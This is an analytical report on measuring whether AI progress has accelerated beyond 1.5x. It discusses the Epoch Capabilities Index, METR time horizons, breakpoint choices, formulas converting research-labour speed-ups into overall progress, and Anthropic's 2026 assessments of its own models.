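A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for testing people. A model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

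score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and α sets how steep the curve is for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units above scores 88%, and three units above scores 95%.

Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

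The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The public ECI rescales these scores so that GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, works the same way.

To look for a speed-up, Ho and colleagues focus on frontier models, those that beat every earlier model. They fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The slope ratio is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it, so a ratio of 1.5 would pass the forum's test.

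If the index rises 1.5 times as fast, the exponential growth rate of effective compute is also roughly 1.5 times as high. Ho and colleagues found that, among models built with the same recipe, capability rises by about the same amount each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor. At their average conversion rate between capability and compute, the frontier's rise of 0.55 units a year equals about a 26-fold yearly increase in effective compute, fairly close to Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold.

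The exchange rate is very uncertain because it comes from only three families of Llama models. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithms become 6x more efficient each year, but the three families give a range of 1x to 50x. A 1.5x speed-up would turn 6x into about 15x, which is well inside that range. Index points are more useful because an error in the exchange rate cancels when we divide one slope by the other.

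### How long a speed-up takes to show

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated models whose capability suddenly began to rise at a multiple of its old rate, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady pace. With moderate noise in the scores, the method detected a 2x acceleration within two to three months if all models sped up. It was hardly any quicker at detecting 4x or 8x. Noise made much more difference. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

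The method also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. Suppose we check 100 periods, 20 of which contain a real speed-up, and the method detects all 20. It would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so most of its alarms would be wrong. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

A stricter test, which requires the extra progress to equal a model's margin of error, takes longer. Anthropic's best models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. At 1.5 times that rate, they would gain 20.4 points a year, which is 6.8 more. Suppose a new model's 95% confidence interval runs from 158.2 to 169.0, or 5.4 points either side of the middle. The extra progress would take 5.4 / 6.8 = 0.79 years, or about nine and a half months, to reach 5.4 points. Before then, a model on the faster path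 will usually be hard to distinguish from one on the old path that happened to score high.

After nine and a half months, the chance of noticing a 1.5-fold rise is still only one in two, because random error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. A four-in-five chance takes nearly fourteen months. Both figures hold only if we know the old trend exactly, and we don't.

If a company produced a new record model every month, each with an independent error of that size, the difference could be detected after about six months. In practice the errors aren't independent, because the models take many of the same tests. Scores can also be more precise than in this example. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8 on the public index, which corresponds to a 95% interval of about 3.8 points either side of the middle. That precision would cut the wait from nine and a half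 months to about seven.

A delay like this matters most when progress keeps accelerating. On the path where each doubling of effective compute takes 80% as long as the one before, the speed-up passes 1.5x in week 8 and 10x in about week 36. If the index rises by a fixed amount with each doubling, it doesn't get 5.4 points above the old trend until about week 26, when the speed-up is already 3x. That would leave about ten weeks of warning before 10x, instead of 28.

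### The trend since 2024

When Ho and colleagues applied their method to real models, it detected a breakpoint in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterward, a slope ratio of 1.95. This was just below their detection threshold of 2x, but would have been well above a threshold of 1.5x.

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date, to each of four measures of capability. It tested how well each curve predicted later data that had been left out of the fit. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times faster. Several curves that bend steadily upwards also predicted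 well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML set of machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training them for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might have gone undetected. Still, the result is a reason for caution, because the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is harder to check, such as writing a good legal argument, may not have sped up nearly as much.

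In the most recent data, which Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, the ECI frontier rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for earlier kinds of model. The ratio of the unrounded rates is about 2.2. Epoch AI describes the reasoning trend as linear, so on public data progress seems to have sped up once, around the autumn of 2024, and then stayed at the new rate.

Anthropic's own index, the AECI, suggests a further increase. METR sent staff to work at the company between August and October 2026 and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times.

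That interval covers only statistical error. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and when it included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Outsiders can't do much to narrow this range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

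### Measuring progress in hours

METR's time horizon expresses AI capability as a length of task instead of as abstract points on an index. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on each task six times, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

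METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recently, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time at about four months. Going from seven months to four is a 1.75-fold speed-up (7/4).

The exact figure depends heavily on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 of the models. The speed-ups in this table use the 196-day doubling time since 2019 as the baseline.

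| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Speed-up | Doubling time, new tasks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 1.2x | 131 days | 1.5x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 1.8x | 89 days | 2.2x |

Measured with the old tasks, the speed-up since 2023 is well below 1.5x. Measured with the new tasks, it is exactly 1.5x, though nothing about AI had changed. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but that it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. The confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which implies a speed-up between 1.2x and 1.8x. All of these speed-ups are slightly too low, because the baseline since 2019 includes the recent fast years.

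The time horizon has since become much less useful for detecting a new acceleration. Only 31 of METR's tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic reports that METR gave only a lower bound for the model's horizon, "at least" 16 hours.

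If the horizon had been exactly 16 hours in April and kept doubling every four months, it would have reached 64 hours by December. METR's tasks can't distinguish 64 hours from 30 or 200. The drop in doubling time from seven months to four is therefore decent evidence about what happened up to early 2026, but almost none about what has happened since.

### When the scale itself is curved

With all of these measures, a claim that progress sped up assumes that a point gained this year is as much of an improvement as a point gained two years ago, and nobody has a good way to check that assumption.

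The same progress can look steady on the ECI and accelerating when measured by the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well. When capability rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, their formula multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 a year. Starting from 1 hour, the horizon would reach about 7.6 hours after one year and about 58 hours after two. The second year's gain in hours is about 7.6 times the first year's, although the two gains are equal on the ECI.

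METR deals with this by counting doublings instead of hours, which makes steady exponential growth a straight line. That is sensible, but it is still a choice. The index also depends on a choice, because its logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 88% to 95%. Similarly, according to *Position* (2025), item response theory can give different ability scores to two models that answer the same share of questions correctly, depending on which questions they get wrong.

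Suppose the best score rises from 140 to 150 in one year and from 150 to 165 in the next. That's a 1.5x speed-up. If we redraw the scale so that the stretch from 150 to 165 counts as only ten points, every model keeps its place in the ranking, but the speed-up disappears. We could also make steady progress look like an acceleration by stretching the top of the scale.

The benchmark results limit how far anyone can reasonably redraw the scale. A gentle curve in the scale also wouldn't normally produce a sharp bend in 2024, so an abrupt break is better evidence of a real change than a line that gradually gets steeper. But the frontier passes each level of capability only once, so if the scale happens to be stretched above the level that the best models reached in 2024, the results would look just like a speed-up that began that year.

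Looking at developers who are a year or so behind would be one way to tell a real change in the rate from an effect of the scale. If their progress sped up at the same time as everyone else's, the change is probably real. If it sped up only when they reached the score at which the leaders had sped up, the scale is the more likely explanation.

The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence that AI progress sped up overall than it looks, because both rely mainly on well-specified tasks that a computer can mark. If developers got much better at training for that kind of task in 2024, both measures would rise faster even if other abilities improved at the same rate as before.

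### Choosing the years

The measured speed-up can also depend on which breakpoint analysts choose, as Epoch AI's published scores show. Among reasoning models that set a new record when they came out, a straight line from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 rises by 12.8 points a year. A line from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 rises by 18.2 points a year, which is 1.4 times as fast. If we move the breakpoint two months later, to GPT-5.2 Pro, the two rates are 14.8 and 15.0, so there is almost no speed-up.

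Fitting a line through all the models is better than this crude calculation, which only joins the ends. But a fitted line has the same weakness when there are only six or seven models on each side of the break. The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview was either 1.9x or 4.3x, depending on which earlier model Anthropic used as the breakpoint. Letting a computer choose the breakpoint, as Ho and colleagues do, stops people from picking the one they like, but it also gives the computer many chances to find a bend in random noise, which probably contributes to the high rate of false alarms.

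The baseline period matters just as much. The rate of 18.2 points a year is 1.4 times the earlier rate for reasoning models, but 2.8 times the rate for the models before them. If the baseline were always the last couple of years, each speed-up would also raise the rate that the next one is measured against. Anthropic's rule for its historical baseline is meant to avoid this problem.

Release dates are a less obvious source of error. Public indices date a model by its release, but the company may have had it for some time. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. A constant delay moves the whole trend line later without changing its slope, but a change in the delay distorts the measured rate. If a company finishes two models three months apart but spends six extra weeks on safety tests before releasing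 the later one, the releases are four and a half months apart, which completely hides a real 1.5x speed-up between the two models.

Using internal dates and unreleased models avoids this, but it can change the measured speed-up. Globaia reports that METR's slope ratio for Anthropic is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. An outsider with only public data would therefore have seen a smaller speed-up, and later.

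Progress can also look faster if companies release many small upgrades instead of a few large ones, because this sets more new records. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in the days between releases with a straight line, so that a month with many releases counted no more than a month with few. Its main conclusions did not change.

Finally, an index is least reliable at the top, which is where any new speed-up would appear. The best models have saturated the older benchmarks, and the newest benchmarks are so hard that few models have done well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these new benchmarks. If so, the first models to make progress on them may score too high on the index, at least until later results correct the estimate.

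### Where 1.5x has already been passed

Whether AI progress has passed 1.5x depends on the measure and, even more, on the baseline.

| Measure | Recent period | Baseline | Speed-up | Past 1.5x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' index | After April 2024 | Before April 2024 | 1.95x | Yes |
| ECI | Reasoning models, to mid-2026 | Non-reasoning models | About 2.2x | Yes |
| Time horizon | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months | 1.75x | Yes |
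| WeirdML index | Reasoning models | Earlier models | None found | No |
| ECI, record models only | From late 2025 to June 2026 | Reasoning models before that | 1.0x to 1.4x | No |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | Since October 2025 | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9x | Probably |
| AECI, all developers' models | Since October 2025 | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.4x | No |

In 2024, the rate of AI progress rose above 1.5 times its level before reasoning models, at least in mathematics and programming. Most estimates are closer to 2 times, which leaves some room for error, although a curved scale could still account for part of the change. Only Anthropic appears to have passed 1.5 times the rate of the first year of reasoning models, and the evidence for that is partly secret and sensitive to the method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of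 this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

The forum thread that introduced the 1.5x test mentions GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so the thread probably dates from then or later. If the right comparison is with the years before reasoning models, AI progress had probably passed the test before anyone proposed it.

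## How faster research labour translates into faster overall progress

The 1.5x test was proposed in a comment as an alternative to another threshold, AI that doubles the pace of research labour. The two thresholds describe the same amount of AI help only if doubling the pace of labour makes overall progress 1.5 times faster. Nobody has properly measured how gains in labour affect progress, so people use simple formulas and argue about the constants.

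### Greenblatt's first formula

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt assumes that two-fifths of AI progress comes from better software and three-fifths from more computing power. Suppose AI makes research labour L times as fast. If researchers never had to wait for computers, software would also improve L times as fast, a gain of L − 1 over the old rate. In practice, a compute bottleneck costs the company some fraction t of that gain. Computing power keeps growing as before, which makes the overall speed-up

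3/5 + 2/5 × (1 + (L − 1)(1 − t))

We can simply add the two parts because the logarithm of effective compute is the sum of a computing part and a software part.

At a labour acceleration of 3x, the formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.8x if the company loses none of the gain and 1.4x if it loses half. Greenblatt's best guess is a loss of about 25%, which gives 1.6x. He also thinks it reasonable to start from the square root of the labour acceleration, so that 4x labour makes software progress twice as fast. At 3x labour, that rule gives an overall speed-up of only 1.3x, which is below his range.

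| Labour acceleration | No loss | 25% loss | 50% loss | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 3x | 1.8x | 1.6x | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 2.2x | 1.9x | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| 10x | 4.6x | 3.7x | 2.8x | 1.9x |

For 10x labour, Greenblatt's own figure is about 3.2x, which implies a loss of about 39%. He compares the loss to an income tax with rising brackets, because computing power gets scarcer relative to labour as labour speeds up. On his figures, the company loses a quarter of the gain up to 3x and about 43% of the further gain between 3x and 10x.

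To speed up overall progress by 1.5x, a company needs to speed up research labour by about 2.7x at a 25% loss, or about 5x under the square-root rule. Doubling the pace of labour speeds up overall progress by only 1.3x or 1.2x, respectively. The forum proposal's two thresholds are therefore inconsistent. AI that does ordinary staff work would count once it had sped up overall progress by 1.2x or 1.3x, while AI that helped in some other way would have to speed it up by 1.5x. If the aim was to treat equal amounts of help equally, either the labour threshold should be nearer 3x or the overall threshold nearer 1.3x.

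This mismatch depends partly on the assumption that software accounts for two-fifths of progress. Anthropic's 2025 estimates of 4.2x a year from training computation and 8.4x from software imply a share of about three-fifths. With that share and a 25% loss, doubling labour makes overall progress 1.45 times as fast, so the two thresholds nearly coincide.

### Other conversions

In his 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt used a different formula. Software progress now runs at

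L^0.55 × C^0.45

times its old rate, where C is the increase in computing power for experiments. Doubling both labour and computing power doubles software progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 1.46x. Greenblatt also raised the software share to about two-thirds. A labour acceleration of 4x then makes software progress about 2.15x as fast and overall progress about 1.75x as fast.

For modest accelerations, the higher software share and the stricter treatment of computing power roughly cancel out. Doubling labour still gives 1.3x overall, and reaching 1.5x takes about 2.8x labour, almost the same as in the first formula with a 25% loss. But Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. Reaching 1.5x overall would take 2.2x labour with an exponent of 0.7 and 6.5x with an exponent of 0.3.

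The formula also assumes that training computation keeps growing at its old pace. If that growth contributed only half as much, a company would need about 3.5x labour, instead of 2.8x, to make progress 1.5 times as fast as before. A slowdown in chip supply would therefore make it harder for AI to reach the 1.5x threshold when progress is measured against a historical baseline.

Greenblatt's formula requires about 5.3x labour for an overall speed-up of 2x, and he understands that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8x. Anthropic was far more cautious in April 2026. It took its staff's reported productivity uplift of about 4x to mean an overall speed-up of less than 2x, and estimated that reaching 2x this way would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe".

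Ten times 4x is 40x, and at 40x labour Greenblatt's formula gives an overall speedup of more than 5x. For the speedup to be only 2x, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, which is below his plausible range. Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish its model or let an outsider review it. He also allowed that Anthropic may have meant only that a survey with no clear definition of productivity might show 40x by the time progress had actually doubled.

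Anthropic's estimate did not hold up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by August the private version of Anthropic's risk report put the acceleration just below two. Staff productivity had presumably not risen tenfold in four months, so either Anthropic's conversion was too pessimistic or much of the acceleration came from something its staff survey didn't measure.

Earlier estimates were much smaller. In late 2024, the AI 2027 forecasters asked four researchers at leading companies how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress. They estimated around 1.15x, which is an overall speed-up of 1.1x if software accounts for two-thirds of progress. Even this may have been too high, because at least two respondents seemed not to have distinguished faster labour from faster progress. By mid-2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the speed-up in coding alone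 at 2x and expected the gain above 1x to double every five months. If the speed-up in all research labour followed that path, it would pass 2.8x in a little over four months, but AI helps more with coding than with other parts of research.

### What Anthropic's staff meant by 4x

The 4x figure comes from a poll in March 2026. Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much output they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4x. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the definition, and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

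The survey question sensibly excludes work that people took on only because of AI, but it doesn't specify whether an employee with 4x the output is like one person working four times as fast or like a team of four. In the first case, Greenblatt's formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.75x. In the second, if the square-root rule for headcount holds, the labour acceleration is only 2x and the overall speed-up is 1.3x. Without knowing which is meant, we can't tell from the survey whether a company has passed 1.5x.

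METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and thought the results gave little information about risk. A larger sample does not fix the framing or the coarse questions.

The steps that AI doesn't speed up also limit how much faster a whole project can go, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has run into this problem because people now can't review code as fast as AI writes it. Its staff also have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

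One argument uses output and so partly avoids self-reports. Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, inferred from this figure that labour had accelerated by more than 2x. Kwa considers a case where other work strictly limits how much code people can produce. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needs as much planning and discussion as before, even instantaneous coding could at most double their output.

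Since output rose eightfold, planning and discussion can't have limited it so strictly. AI may be speeding up the rest of the work too. Or engineers may be producing a lot of code that needs little planning, which probably explains a good part of the increase. Anthropic says that 8x almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Even a genuine 4x might not be enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how much each improvement in AI must help research for the loop to sustain itself. They estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 6.5 points. They assume that algorithmic efficiency grows about as fast as research effort, with both roughly tripling each year. Each extra point must then raise research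 effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still hard to distinguish from zero. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is well below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think even 4x is very likely too high.

However, the average doesn't show the recent trend. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19%, enough to sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

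### Can better research replace more chips?

All these conversions depend on how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A higher σ means easier substitution. If σ is 0, research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions, so extra labour alone achieves nothing. If σ is exactly 1, the formula has a fixed exponent for labour and another for computing power, as Greenblatt's does.

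The table shows how much faster software progress becomes when labour speeds up and computing power for experiments stays the same. It gives labour and computing power equal weight.

| σ | 2x labour | 10x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5x | 4.6x | No limit |
| 1 | 1.4x | 3.2x | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |

Unless σ is close to 0, its value makes little difference when labour doubles, but a very large one when labour grows tenfold or more. The long-running dispute about compute bottlenecks therefore matters more for whether progress could become ten times faster than for whether it reaches 1.5 times.

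The best-known attempt to estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gave two contradictory answers. Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by buying a lot more computing power per employee, then computing power and labour are probably good substitutes. On this reasoning, they estimated σ at 2.58.

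But it may be better to count experiments than units of computation, because a realistic experiment needs more computation as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried counting how many experiments near the size of the latest models a company could afford. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as you would expect if staff couldn't replace them. This version put σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

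The truth probably lies somewhere in between, because researchers can learn some things from small experiments but not everything. The data can't show where, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI that year, with final training runs using only 10% of research and development compute and experiments using the rest, though the sources may define training differently. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the result if the true ratio was constant, but if companies shifted towards experiments over the decade, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate could be badly wrong.

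Researchers who have worked at AI companies tend to think the bottleneck is real but that people could do a lot to ease it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five of them in March 2024. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that computing power kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

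They also suggested that AI researchers could get round it by watching every experiment and stopping the unpromising ones early, removing subtle bugs, and choosing experiments more carefully. One researcher thought some experiments were so much more valuable than others that picking more of the best ones would help a great deal. Another thought people already chose well, and that noisy results limited how much better anyone could get. Small experiments use little compute, but some methods work only at scale. For example, training on human feedback works on GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2.

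The interviewers spoke to only five people, all of whom they already knew, so the sample is very small and may be biased. Nobody has experience of a company with 900 times the labour, either. The interviews are more useful for their list of ways around the bottleneck than for their numbers.

Forecasters have also used a thought experiment about an AI company that has only a week to do its research, but can use as much computation in that week as a normal company uses in a year. It has a fifth of the usual staff, and none of them is better than the average researcher. Most people would expect it to make far less progress than a normal company makes in a year, perhaps no more than the normal company makes in a tenth of that time. If losing so much labour slows progress this much, gaining a similar amount should speed it up to a similar degree. A company with 50 times as many researchers, all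 of them excellent and 50 times as fast, should then make software progress at least ten times faster. The argument's proponents guess about 20 times.

The argument's weak point is that AI companies have developed their methods around the amount of labour and computing power they have. A company that suddenly had hundreds of thousands of chips for each researcher, and a week to use them, would waste most of the chips. If it had always worked under those conditions, it would have automated more of its experiments years ago and coped much better. The slow company's failure is therefore partly due to the sudden change, and may exaggerate how much labour matters. A company that suddenly gained thousands of AI researchers would also need time to reorganise, which could make its gains smaller at first.

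*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides more direct evidence by testing how well AI systems choose experiments. In each of eight research tasks, a human expert or an AI model decided which experiments to run on a single chip, with a budget of 40 hours of computation. The same AI coding agent carried out all the experiments, so coding skill made no difference. If a model needed 10 hours of computation to reach a score that took the best expert 20, it counted as 2x on computation.

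Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3x, with a 95% interval of 1.15x to 4.4x. The figure for the best models had been doubling every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If company research worked the same way, better choices would have the same effect as 2.3 times the computing power for experiments. Under Greenblatt's 2026 formula, this would speed up overall progress by about 1.3x even if labour got no faster.

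The test favours AI somewhat, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. The models mostly got better at reaching a given score sooner. Their final scores, regardless of how much computation they used, showed no acceleration, so an AI that reaches an expert's result in half the time may still stop making progress soon afterwards.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that software progress can make experiments need less computing power. But it points out that computing power and software improved together in the past, so some gains that people credit to software may have been possible only because computing power was growing. If so, the two-thirds share in Greenblatt's formula is too high for a period when computing power stops growing, and faster labour would help less than the formula implies.

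AI systems that do research also use computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. If this growth continues, running AI for coding will eventually compete with experiments for compute, unless the company gets many more chips.

So far, the bottleneck doesn't seem to have stopped progress from speeding up. According to Lorica, METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports the expectation of faster progress, though it concerns a company whose computing power was still growing.

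The views are easier to compare if we express each as an exponent on labour in Greenblatt's 2026 formula, assuming software accounts for two-thirds of progress. For the interviews and the slow companies, this requires treating 30 or 50 times as many researchers as equivalent to a speedup of the square root of that number.

| Basis | Implied exponent on labour | Labour needed for 1.5x overall |
|---|---|---|
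| Anthropic's April 2026 judgement | About 0.25 | About 9x |
| AI Futures Project's model | About 0.44 | About 3.6x |
| Slow companies | About 0.5 | About 3x |
| Greenblatt's best guess | 0.55 | 2.8x |
| Forethought's interviews | 0.2 to 0.7 | 2.3x to 22x |

For 2x labour to give 1.5x overall, the exponent would have to be about 0.8. None of these views supports one that high.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that could narrow the range. A company could give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and see how much each achieves. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If extra researchers alone would help nearly as much as both, computing power isn't much of a bottleneck.

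### Trials and self-reports

Converting labour acceleration into overall progress is only useful with a good estimate of labour acceleration, and controlled trials give much lower estimates than surveys. METR found that returning developers took 18% less time, which means they worked 1.22 times as fast. The most favourable end of its interval is 38% less time, or 1.6 times as fast. If these were labour accelerations at an AI company, Greenblatt's formula would give overall speed-ups of about 1.1x and 1.2x.

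One defence of the surveys is that developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. A few such tasks could raise the average speed-up a lot. But *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of only 12% even on the submitted tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and about 25% for the developer whom AI helped most. Selection could still hide large gains, but only if the missing tasks were very different from the submitted ones.

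Surveys can be checked against the trials for one period, spring 2025. When METR asked technical workers how much AI had raised the value of their work, the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025, and the developers in it took 19% longer with AI, which means they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. The survey answer for March 2025 is about one and a half times the trial result.

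The comparison is crude, because the survey's respondents were different people and were asked about value instead of time. Still, if Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their 4x estimate should have been about 2.6x. Under Greenblatt's formula, that gives just under 1.5x overall progress, while his own guess of 1.55x labour gives 1.2x.

Neither kind of evidence is reliable by itself. The trials are more rigorous, but they tested AI from 2025 on developers who mostly weren't building AI models. Anthropic's poll covers people who do build them, using a much better model, but people are often wrong about their own speed. In the spring of 2026, the labour acceleration at the leading companies was probably between 1.5x and 3x, which means an overall speed-up from AI of roughly 1.2x to 1.55x.

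### Working backwards from 2x

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, which provides another test of the conversion. If faster labour were the only cause, that speedup would require a labour acceleration of about 5.3x under Greenblatt's formula, or about 8x under the AI Futures Project's model. Even the uncorrected answers from Anthropic's staff in March were lower than that.

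Labour may have sped up a lot between March and October, as Anthropic's models improved. AI may also have made better use of the computing power available for experiments. Greenblatt's formula would give an overall acceleration of about 2.1x if labour sped up 3x and AI also provided the 2.3x gain that Jaffe and Sherburn measured. This probably counts some of AI's contribution twice, because good judgement about experiments is part of what makes AI labour valuable. If neither explanation is enough, something other than AI must have caused a good part of the acceleration.

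## Whether the cause can be established: Anthropic's models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so far ahead of its earlier ones that the company's progress passed a test for a 1.5x acceleration wherever Anthropic put the breakpoint. Anthropic judged that human researchers, rather than AI, had caused the jump. It therefore hadn't reached its own threshold, which requires a doubling of the rate of progress with AI plausibly a substantial cause. In November it told investors that it had now reached that threshold.

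Anthropic published a good deal about both judgments, and outside reviewers saw some of what it held back, so the case is a useful test of whether anyone can work out why AI progress has sped up.

### One jump, several slopes

Anthropic measured the acceleration with its internal index, the AECI, which is based on the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It plotted only its own models that had set a new company record. The slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on which of the last three models before Mythos Preview was used as the breakpoint.

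The range may be this wide because a slope ratio is a poor way to describe a single jump. Suppose a company's models have been improving steadily, and the newest one is six months ahead of the trend. If it is compared with a model that came out two months earlier, the company has made eight months of progress in two, a ratio of 4x. If it is compared with a model that came out seven months earlier, the company has made thirteen months of progress in seven, a ratio of 1.86x. Both ratios describe the same jump, and they are close to the two ends of Anthropic's range.

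The ratio also shrinks with time if nothing else happens.

| Time from breakpoint to newest model | Ratio after a single six-month jump | Ratio after a lasting doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4x | 2x |
| 4 months | 2.5x | 2x |
| 7 months | 1.86x | 2x |
| 12 months | 1.5x | 2x |
| 24 months | 1.25x | 2x |

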